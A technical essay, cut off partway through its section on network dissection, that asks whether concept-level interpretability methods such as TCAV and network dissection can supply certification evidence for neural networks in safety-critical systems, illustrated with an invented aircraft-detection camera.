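# Can concept-level interpretability findings count as certification evidence?

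## What a certifier needs from evidence, and what concept-level methods offer

Concept-level interpretability is the study of which human ideas a neural network represents and uses. Researchers search inside a trained network, such as one that sorts photographs, for properties that people can name, such as "striped", "wheel" or "pedestrian". They report findings like "this part of the network responds to wheels" or "stripes raise the network's score for zebra". In certification, an authority such as an aviation regulator decides whether a product is safe enough to enter service. The authority works largely from documents, and a documented result becomes certification evidence when the authority accepts it as support for a specific claim about the product. Companies now want to put neural networks into aircraft and cars, but much of the usual evidence for software does not fit such networks.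 Safety engineers have therefore started to ask whether concept-level findings could fill part of the gap.

The following example, used throughout, is invented. A company builds a camera system for small aircraft, with a neural network that marks other aircraft in the picture so that the pilot can avoid them. The company claims that the network responds to the shape of the other aircraft, not to the sky behind it. Photographs of flying aircraft nearly always contain sky, so a network that relied on smooth blue backgrounds could score well on them but miss an aircraft in front of a hillside.

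### The argument behind a certificate

Testing is the obvious evidence for safety, but the most critical systems can't be tested for long enough. In commercial aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole service life of an aircraft type, or about one failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. Demonstrating this reliability through testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and running 1,000 copies at once would still take over a century.

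Authorities can certify airliners because engineers have more to go on than failure-free hours. If the engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, then n hours without a critical failure make it likely that another 10n will pass without one. That prior confidence has to come from knowledge of how the system works and how people built it. An interpretability finding about what a network responds to might justify some of it.

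Engineers set out their reasons for trusting a system in an assurance case, or a safety case when the subject is safety. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling" argument, supported by evidence, that a system will do what its makers intend in a defined use and environment. The top-level claim is the one the developer wants the authority to accept. Sub-claims support it, the argument explains why they are enough, and evidence supports the lowest-level claims. The environment is part of the claim. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, which presents a method called AMLAS for building such cases, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) insist that a machine-learning component can be called safe only in the context of a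 particular system, role and setting.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from a University of York project in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing these arguments. A fragment for the aircraft detector might contain the following elements.

| Label | Element and its shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle) | The detector finds approaching aircraft reliably enough for its role |
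| C1 | Context (rounded box) | Daylight flight, within the stated weather and range limits |
| S1 | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument over measured performance and over what the detections depend on |
| A1 | Assumption (oval marked "A") | The test images represent the skies and terrain of the operating area |
| G2 | Goal | The detector meets its required detection rate on independent images |
| Sn1 | Solution (circle) | Test campaign results |
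| G3 | Goal | The detector's output depends on aircraft shape and not on the sky |
| Sn2 | Solution | Concept analysis report |

Solid-headed arrows run from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and from those goals to their solutions. Hollow-headed arrows attach the context and the assumption. In GSN, a "solution" is a reference to an item of evidence. The arrow from G3 to Sn2 is an assertion that the concept analysis is enough to establish G3.

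SCSC states that the notation only documents an argument somebody is putting forward, so drawing the arrow does not make the assertion true. The notation does help a reviewer dispute a specific link, and for concept-level methods the link to dispute is the one between G3 and Sn2.

### What makes evidence usable

Assessors review the developer's case rather than rebuild it, and may commission an independent analysis if they have doubts. Each item of evidence therefore has to come with enough information for an outsider to judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a package that describes the results, where they came from, and which methods and tools produced them.

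Evidence also has to bear on the exact claim. Bloomfield and Rushby divide its use into two steps. The first supports a claim about "something measured", for example that the engineers ran certain tests and that these exercised a certain amount of the code. The second goes from there to a claim about "something useful", such as that the program contains no unreachable code. This second step needs a theory to justify it.

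Their cautionary example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the counts came only from planes that had returned, so they showed where a plane could take damage and survive. Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. A concept analysis also has to get from a measured claim to a useful one. The measured claim might be that a small classifier, fed with the detector's internal numbers, picks out winged shapes 94% of the time. The useful claim is G3, and an argument is needed to connect the measurement to it.

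Evidence should also come out differently when the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several measures of this, among them one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. For evidence E and claim C it is

weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept analysis reports "depends on shape" for 95% of the detectors that really do depend on shape, and for 50% of those that do not. The ratio inside the logarithm is 1.9, and an assessor who began at even odds should end up about 66% confident. If the false alarm rate were 1% instead, the ratio would be 95 and the assessor could be 99% confident. The same report supports the claim weakly or strongly depending on an error rate that is nowhere in the report itself. To learn that rate, somebody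 has to run the analysis on networks for which the right answer is already known.

Reproducibility partly means getting the same answer when the analysis is rerun. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Neogi (2024) adds the condition that different assurance methods should not contradict each other. For the detector, this would mean that a second team using its own example images reaches the same conclusion about shape and sky, and that a different type of analysis does not contradict it.

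A certifier also needs to trust the tool, because if a developer relies on a program's output instead of checking something by hand, a fault in the program becomes a fault in the case. Aviation establishes this trust through a process called tool qualification. Neogi lists its governing document, DO-330, among the existing standards that may carry over to machine learning. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, European guidance already requires applicants to qualify the training environment if they want certification credit for it. An interpretability tool whose output is used as Sn2 in the case would presumably face a similar requirement.

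### Why neural networks strain the usual evidence

Engineers develop conventional airborne software by refining written requirements into a design and then into code. DO-178C, the standard that US and European authorities both accept for such software, depends on people being able to trace the code back to those requirements. If a piece of code does not trace to a requirement, a reviewer can ask why it is there.

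A neural network offers nothing comparable to trace. Its behaviour comes from its weights, numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the network's answers fit a collection of examples. No engineer chose any of them to meet a requirement. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) says that a network's weights, neurons and layers, and even the lines of code that run it, do not represent design choices made to meet a requirement.

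Coverage measures also fail for neural networks. In ordinary software, they show how much of the program the tests have exercised, which helps expose unintended functions. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Cofer therefore asks how anyone can show that training did not introduce unintended behaviour.

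The specification is also thin, because the detector's training images are labelled only "aircraft" or "no aircraft", with nothing about wings, tails or sky. Safety engineers call the difference between what they intend and what they manage to specify the semantic gap. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) attributes it partly to developers not setting the parameters directly. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, try to narrow the gap by writing concepts into the specification. They define a roadwork sign as a white, triangular sign with a construction symbol, and train a network called a concept bottleneck model to predict those properties before it names the sign. An equivalent specification for the detector would list wings, fuselage and tail.

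A real network has had a problem similar to the invented detector's. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classified photographs into 20 categories with excellent test accuracy. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

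An older type of classifier in the same study recognised horses largely by a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag on to a picture of a car changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The study's title refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, was reading its questioners' faces. Because these are benchmark models from some years ago, they cannot show how common the fault is in products, but they do show that a model with the fault can still score well on a test. An explanation method revealed the fault.

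### Layers, activations and directions

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A high-definition colour frame contains about 6.2 million, though engineers usually shrink it first. The network processes the list in stages called layers, which are made up of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple fixed function, and passes the result on. The last layer produces the output, here a score for "aircraft".

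A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. If a layer has 500 units, its activations for one image are a list of 500 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with 500 dimensions. Images that have something in common may have points in the same region of that space. A direction in the space specifies a way to change all 500 numbers together in fixed proportions. Moving a point along a particular direction might make the activations more like those of images with wings. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when something earlier in the network, such as a pixel or a layer's activations, changes very slightly.

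A concept, in this field, is a property people can name and recognise in inputs. Four tools recur in what follows:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict whether a concept is present in the input.
- A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of a concept from other examples.
- Network dissection labels single units by comparing the image regions where a unit is active with regions that people have marked with a concept.
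- A saliency map is an image of which input pixels a method credits for the output.

Saliency maps differ from the other methods because they contain no concepts. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes which part of an image a network responds to from what it detects there. If a map highlights the outline of the other aircraft, the detector might be responding to the shape of the wings or to a dark patch against a bright background. Concept methods aim to distinguish between these possibilities.

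### Presence, use and absence

When the company presents its concept analysis it could be making claims of quite different strengths. A presence claim is that a concept can be read from the network's activations. A use claim is that the network's output depends on the concept. An absence claim is that the output does not depend on some unwanted feature. With c for the concept, h for a layer's activations and y for the output, one can write them roughly as follows:

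- Presence: P(c | h) ≠ P(c). Knowing the activations improves a guess about whether the concept is there.
- Use: P(y | do(h → h′)) ≠ P(y), where h′ is h with the concept altered. The "do" means that somebody makes the change, as opposed to waiting for it to occur.
- Absence: |y(a, s) − y(a, s′)| ≤ ε for every aircraft a and every pair of skies s and s′ within the stated operating conditions, where ε is a tolerance too small to matter.

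The presence of a concept is the easiest thing to show. The company collects images with and without winged shapes, records the activations and trains a probe on them. But plenty of information passes through a network without affecting its answer, and the probe is a separate classifier with its own training. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, warn that the probe may have found only a correlation between activations and concept that the network itself does not use.

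Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung covers observed associations, the next covers the effects of deliberate changes, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. A probe's success belongs on the lowest rung, because another concept encoded earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the output. They also cite work in which a probe was highly accurate, but pushing the activations along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

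A use claim therefore needs an intervention, in which the company alters the shape information, in the image or in the activations, and shows that the score changes. The result covers only the conditions tested, and it does not show that shape is the only influence on the score. If shape and sky always vary together in the company's images, a direction labelled "aircraft shape" might mix the two, and moving along it could change the score because of either one. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for text, where sentiment and topic may shift together and a method then recovers a blend of both.

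Showing that the detector ignores a concept takes even more evidence. One clear effect is enough to show that it uses shape, but no single result can show that it ignores the sky, because that claim covers every sky in the operating conditions and every route through the network. If a probe for "blue sky" fails, the sky may still be encoded in another layer, or in a form that the probe cannot detect. Manual inspection can also miss a dependence. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected saliency maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing the padding fault, and found it only when they grouped the maps automatically.

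The company could test this directly by repainting the sky behind thousands of aircraft and checking the score. Bloomfield and Rushby's arithmetic implies that, without other evidence, 10,000 repainted skies with no failure give about even odds of no failure in the next 10,000, provided the new skies resemble the old. Cofer thought in 2023 that developers could use mathematical proof or extremely dense testing to justify the absence of unintended behaviour in networks with a handful of simple numerical inputs, but not yet in complex networks such as those that process images.

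G3 combines a use claim about shape with an absence claim about sky. Bloomfield and Rushby require separate support for each part of a two-part claim. A detector can respond to both wings and blue sky, so convincing evidence that it uses shape would not show that it ignores sky.

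## Concept activation vectors: from striped zebras to medical images

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is an influential attempt to get evidence for a use claim from a trained network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they asked, among other things, whether a network's output for "zebra" depends on stripes. The method needs no retraining, and it can test concepts that nobody labelled during training because the analyst defines each concept with example pictures.

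### From example pictures to a score

To test stripes, an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. For some concepts Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search engine.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network and record the activations. Write f(x) for the activations of picture x.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It computes a weighted sum, w · f(x) + b, and answers "striped" when the sum is positive. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two groups.
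4. Take the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV, v = w / ‖w‖.
5. For each zebra picture, calculate how the network's zebra output would respond to a tiny step along the CAV.
6. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which the response is positive.

The quantity in step 5 is a directional derivative. With h for the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the zebra output, it is

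S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. In a toy layer with two units, suppose the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1). Then S = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra output for that picture. Step 6 turns these values into the TCAV score:

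TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

A score near 1 means a step towards the concept nearly always raises the output, and a score near 0 means it nearly always lowers it. Around 0.5, the step raises the output about as often as it lowers it.

The classifier in step 3 produces a CAV from any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random sets, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) refine this comparison in *Explaining Explainability* by also training CAVs on random pictures alone and using the average score of those CAVs as the neutral level for each layer.

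In a variant for similar concepts, the analyst replaces the random pictures with pictures of the other concepts. When testing stripes, for example, the analyst uses pictures of dots and mesh, so that the CAV has to capture what distinguishes stripes from other textures.

### Direction without size

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x). Suppose the company with the aircraft detector tests a "wing" concept on 200 pictures of aircraft, and S(x) is positive for 150 of them. The score is then 150/200 = 0.75, but three very different detectors could produce that number.

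| Invented detector | S(x) for the 150 positive pictures | S(x) for the other 50 | TCAV score | Average S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.001 | −0.001 | 0.75 | +0.0005 |
| B | +4 | −1 | 0.75 | +2.75 |
| C | +0.001 | −4 | 0.75 | −1.0 |

Detector A hardly responds to the wing direction, while detector B responds strongly. In detector C, the concept lowers the output on average, although the TCAV score suggests that wings help.

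Testing for statistical significance doesn't solve this problem. With 500 runs, an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, the standard error is about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The concept would count as significant even though its score is almost neutral. The standard score ignores the size of S(x), though Kim and colleagues point out that one could use a measure that includes it. Even with such a measure, the analyst would have to say how far activations really vary along the CAV, because a large response per unit step matters little if real pictures never differ by more than a hundredth of a unit.

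### Zebras, captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Stripes came out as important for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and the Siberian husky concept for "dogsled". In one layer, the "dotted" concept had a high score for "zebra" but failed the significance test. The CAVs that passed consistently ranked stripes first. Some findings were less welcome, such as a strong link between a "female" concept and the class "apron".

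Most of these results are what a person would have guessed, which limits their value as evidence for the method. A tool that only returned plausible associations would also link stripes with zebras. One experiment is more informative because the researchers could independently check what the network was using.

For that experiment they took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In one training set the caption always matched the picture. In the others, they replaced some of the captions with random words, in a different proportion for each set. They trained four networks on these sets, then tested each network on pictures with no caption. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture, and if it collapsed, the network had been relying on the caption.

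For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were both high. For cucumbers, networks trained with more caption noise were more accurate without captions, and the TCAV score rose with that accuracy. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps of the same networks and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

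This supports TCAV, but only on an easy version of the problem. A printed word and a photographed cab look nothing alike, so the two CAVs are unlikely to be confused with each other. Four networks are also far too few to estimate the method's false alarm rate.

The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use at that grade and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1 (mild), the scores only partly matched medical practice, because a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 (moderate) also scored fairly high. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on that sign for grade 1.

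So TCAV offered a plausible explanation for a known error, and a developer could use it to decide what to fix. It is weaker as certification evidence because the finding relies on a TCAV score matching a pattern of mistakes. Showing that the aneurysms caused the mistakes would require another experiment, such as editing the aneurysms out of the photographs.

### Which pictures stand for the concept

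A CAV labelled "wing" summarises whatever distinguishes one set of pictures from another. If the company collects its wing pictures at airports, the CAV may partly encode tarmac. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of pictures matters. Using a single network that classifies scenes, they trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling", "box" and "rock", with one CAV trained on pictures from the ADE20k dataset and the other on pictures from the Pascal dataset.

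Both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it. But the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, averaged below 0.1 over the 32 concepts. Among five concepts picked at random, "ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.267, and "rock" had −0.024. The layer had 512 units, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the agreement was only a little better than chance.

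The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets are the cause. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. The experiment covers only one network, and it compares the CAVs, not the TCAV scores calculated from them. Two different CAVs can give the same score, but an assessor couldn't assume that they would.

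Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend example pictures that resemble the data the network was trained on. To check the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the example pictures and measuring how often the result reproduces the original network's predictions. In their test, it did so 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so neither set came close to covering what the network had learned. For the detector, the natural standard would be its stated operating conditions, so the example pictures should show wings at the distances, angles and light levels where it has to work.

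A second recommendation is to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. It is odd to say that a network recognises bathrooms by their showers if showers are harder to recognise than bathrooms. In tests with another concept method, "bathroom" scored 43.3, "toilet" 39.9 and "shower" 18.8 on a scale where higher means easier to learn.

### Rerunning the analysis

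Even when the concept pictures stay the same, the random pictures change from run to run, and the CAV changes with them. One reason is that the layers are so large. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, has 100,352 activations, each of which is a dimension. An analyst with 60 striped and 60 random pictures has only 120 points in that space, and a great many boundaries will separate the striped pictures from the random ones.

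In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that this variation shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random pictures grows, so doubling N halves it. They measure the variation by adding up the variances of all the CAV's components. Their experiments on image, table, text and image-and-text models, with N between 10 and 300, followed the 1/N rule closely.

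In most settings, by contrast, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, however many random pictures were used. The proposed explanation is that some inputs lie close to the point where S(x) = 0. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of S(x) for these inputs, and because the score counts only signs, each flip counts in full. A practitioner might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

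Averaging over s independent runs divides the variance by s, so if a single run has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.02. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise splitting a fixed stock of random pictures across many modest runs to get a stable TCAV score, but using them all in one large run to get a stable CAV.

This settles the part of the reproducibility problem that comes from the random pictures. The theorem holds the concept pictures fixed, and the CAV converges to a limit that depends on them. More random pictures would therefore make a CAV based on Pascal and one based on ADE20k each more repeatable, without bringing the two closer together.

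A faster way to compute CAVs has a similar strength and a similar limit. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, drop the classifier and use averages:

v ∝ (mean activations of the concept pictures) − (mean activations of all pictures)

If the activations of both groups follow bell-shaped distributions that spread equally in every direction, this method gives the same result as the classical Fisher's linear discriminant. It was on average 46 times faster than the usual classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), and about as accurate. Over eight networks, the average similarity between its CAVs from repeated runs was between 0.60 and 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM on the seven networks where it finished in time.

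Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to the design, because the concept images stay the same and only the overall average changes. FastCAV also fails occasionally. In one layer of a vision transformer, an SVM recognised a concept with 95% accuracy, while FastCAV managed 55%, close to chance. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases. FastCAV's speed matters for certification mainly because it makes testing many layers and example sets practical. The researchers left layer consistency and entanglement to future work.

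### Object detectors

The aircraft detector, unlike a zebra classifier, can report several objects in one picture. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) adapted TCAV to this case in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* by computing the gradient separately for each detected box. For an object the detector missed, they use the discarded box that best overlaps its true position, so an analyst can also examine which concepts counted against detecting it.

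They tested three object detectors and three classifiers, using the concepts "legs", "head" and "torso" for the detectors. For each concept, they trained 15 CAVs with different starting conditions and calculated a stability score between 0 and 1. The score is the average cosine similarity between the 15 CAVs multiplied by a measure of how well the CAVs distinguish the concept from the other concepts. In the earliest layer they tested in YOLOv5, a popular detector, rerunning the same analysis on the same network gave substantially different directions, with an average similarity of 0.346 and a stability score of 0.199.

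Their main remedy is to average each channel of the layer over all image positions before training the CAV. A channel is the set of units that apply the same filter at different places in the picture. Averaging leaves far fewer numbers to fit, and stability rose to 0.732 in the same layer and reached 0.915 in the best layer. However, such a CAV can no longer represent where in the picture a concept appears. They also recommend about 60 example pictures per concept, beyond which stability improved little.

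The gradient is another source of trouble, because tiny changes to a picture can change it a lot. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient with one averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture. The sign of S(x) stayed the same in at least 90% of cases in every layer, and they call the effect minimal. In the worst layer of ResNet-50, smoothing turned 66 of 1,500 values from positive to negative and 80 from negative to positive. The total number of positives rose only from 733 to 747, so a score that counts positives would hardly change. The effect matters more to an investigator who wants to know why the detector missed one particular aircraft, because they have only one value to examine, and smoothing changed the sign of roughly one value in ten in that layer. The researchers advise smoothing in early layers, where the problem is worst, although it takes more than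 50 times as much computation.

### Layers that disagree

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and its results can differ between layers of the same network. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with real photographs and with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which they control which concepts define each class. In one network trained on Elements, the score for "cross" suggested a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The CAVs recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer, so poor classifiers don't explain the difference. In ResNet-50, scores from the second-to-last layer they tested suggested that stripes raise the output for "tiger" and "leopard", while scores from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to stripes.

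They also proved that CAVs in two layers can have exactly the same effect for every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a periodic one whose period matches the CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition. They interpret this to mean that CAVs in different layers capture different aspects of a concept.

To see how common outright disagreement is, they took the significant scores for each pair of concept and class and computed

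consistency = | 2 × (share of layers with a score above the neutral level − 0.5) |

The result is 1 if all layers point the same way and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50, so the layers mostly agreed. But 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers pointed the opposite way from the rest. A developer who tests ten layers and reports one could often choose which answer to report. Nicolson and colleagues recommend creating CAVs for several layers, which would be more useful to a certifier if the list of layers were fixed before anyone saw the scores.

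### Concepts that come mixed

The problem most relevant to the aircraft detector is entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also responds to another. Formally, a CAV for concept 1 is entangled with concept 2 if pictures that contain concept 2 always lie further along the CAV than pictures that don't. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately produced entanglement using three versions of Elements. Colours and shapes were independent in the first, only triangles could be red in the second, and red and triangle always occurred together in the third. The similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose with each version, and in the third it came close to the similarity between repeated CAVs for the same concept.

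They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. With independent colours, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second version, "red" also scored high. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the high score was misleading. That conclusion may be too quick, because red reliably indicates a triangle in this dataset, and a network could give it some weight and still get every image right. The score can't show whether the network used red, which a safety argument would need to establish.

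The company's training pictures are in much the same state as the second or third version of Elements, so a high TCAV score for "wing" could reflect the sky. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts, so the company could check whether its "wing" and "blue sky" CAVs are similar. This check can reveal entanglement but not remove it. If training never required the network to represent wings and sky separately, no choice of example pictures is guaranteed to separate them, and the company would have to change the skies in the pictures themselves.

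CAVs can also depend on position. When the researchers trained CAVs on pictures with stripes only on the left, the resulting CAV represented "stripes on the left". For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the left-sided concepts scored high, and the right-sided ones often did not differ from the neutral level. To detect this dependence, the researchers rearrange the CAV into the layer's original grid of image positions and plot its length at each one. An uneven plot shows that some regions count more than others. CAVs for different regions can also be used to test whether a detector responds to wings wherever they appear in the frame, as it should.

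### A skin cancer network

Nicolson and colleagues applied their own advice to a medical task. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin, with an AUC of 0.91, and tested 15 concepts. Twelve were clinical features labelled by experts, such as irregular streaks. The other three, dark corners, dark borders and rulers in the picture, should have no bearing on the diagnosis.

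With random pictures as the comparison set, the classifiers for the clinical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers replaced the random pictures with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The TCAV scores looked convincing because many were consistent across layers, and the irregular features raised the output for "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect.

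The researchers then compared the CAVs and found that "regular vascular structures" had zero or negative similarity to every other concept except its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". These two were probably similar because both CAVs used the same comparison pictures and had learned what set those pictures apart. The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores. Yet the results had passed significance tests, agreed across layers and matched expert opinion, so an assessor who saw only the scores would have had little reason to object.

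The classifiers for the nuisance concepts were more accurate, at 80–90%, but at first most of the concepts' scores were not significant. A developer who stopped there might have reported that the network ignores rulers. The position plots showed that the "dark borders" CAV mainly captured borders at the top of the picture, so the researchers retrained the nuisance CAVs with randomly flipped pictures. More of the scores then became significant, and there was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. For rulers, one layer suggested a positive influence on the malignant output and another a negative one, and the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than a percentage point.

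### What a certifier could accept

The accuracy of the classifier behind a CAV, measured on pictures it was not trained on, supports only a presence claim for that layer.

The TCAV score supports a use claim, but a limited one. A directional derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change inside the network, so if S(x) is positive, the output would rise after a tiny step along the direction v. But only a correlation in the example pictures justifies calling that direction "wing". The score therefore shows that the output is sensitive, near the pictures tested, to something that went along with wings in the analyst's collection. To conclude that "the detector uses aircraft shape", the company has to rule out the other things that went along with wings.

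A TCAV score does not support the claim that a network ignores a concept. Suppose blue sky strongly raises the detector's output for half the pictures and strongly lowers it for the other half. The score is 0.5, the same as for a network that ignores the sky. A non-significant result may also come from a poor CAV, as the flipped pictures showed in the melanoma case. TCAV also tests only the concepts somebody supplies, so it can miss a shortcut that nobody suspected.

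If a developer offers a TCAV score in support of a use claim, the minimum to report with it would be:

- Both sets of example pictures, with their sources and a comparison with the stated operating conditions, plus the scores from a second set that another team collected independently.
- The accuracy of each CAV's classifier on unseen pictures, for every layer.
- The scores for all layers on a list fixed in advance, including those that contradict the claim or failed the significance test.
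- The number of runs, the spread between them and the neutral level from random CAVs.
- The size of the responses S(x), compared with how far real pictures vary along the CAV.
- The similarity between the CAV and those of related and unwanted concepts, with position plots wherever the layer allows them.
- The result of changing the concept in the pictures themselves and measuring the output.
- The error rate of the same procedure on networks where the right answer is known.

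## Network dissection: giving single units a name

In network dissection, an analyst takes each unit in a layer and looks for the concept that best matches it. This reverses TCAV, in which the analyst starts with a concept and looks for a matching direction inside the network. If network dissection worked perfectly, the company with the aircraft detector could give an assessor a list of units and the concepts they respond to, with one unit for wings, another for tail fins and none for sky.

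Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Network Dissection*. They use "unit" to mean a whole channel, so for each picture a unit outputs a coarse grid of numbers. This grid, called an activation map, shows where the channel's filter responded and how strongly.

### From activation map to label

The method needs pictures in which the concepts are already marked. Bau and colleagues combined five existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

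The analyst then goes through these steps for each unit:

1. Run the Broden pictures through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture (upsampling), filling in the gaps by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold. These are the unit's active region.
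5. For every concept, score how well the active regions match the labelled regions.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Here M is the active region in a picture, L is the region labelled with the concept, and the bars mean "number of pixels". The sums run over all pictures with labels of the relevant type.

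Suppose that in one picture the wing covers 400 pixels, the unit is active on 300, and the two regions share 100. The union is 400 + 300 − 100 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 100/600, or about 0.17. Two-thirds of the active region is off the wing, and the unit misses three-quarters of the wing. Yet 0.17 is a good score by the field's standards. The 30 units that Bau, Zhou and colleagues chose to display on the *Network Dissection* project page score from 0.058 to 0.293.

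### What a label earned at 0.04 is worth

If the same two regions overlapped by only 27 pixels, the unit would get the label "wing", because 27/673 is just over 0.04. About 91% of the area where the unit is active would then be something other than wing.

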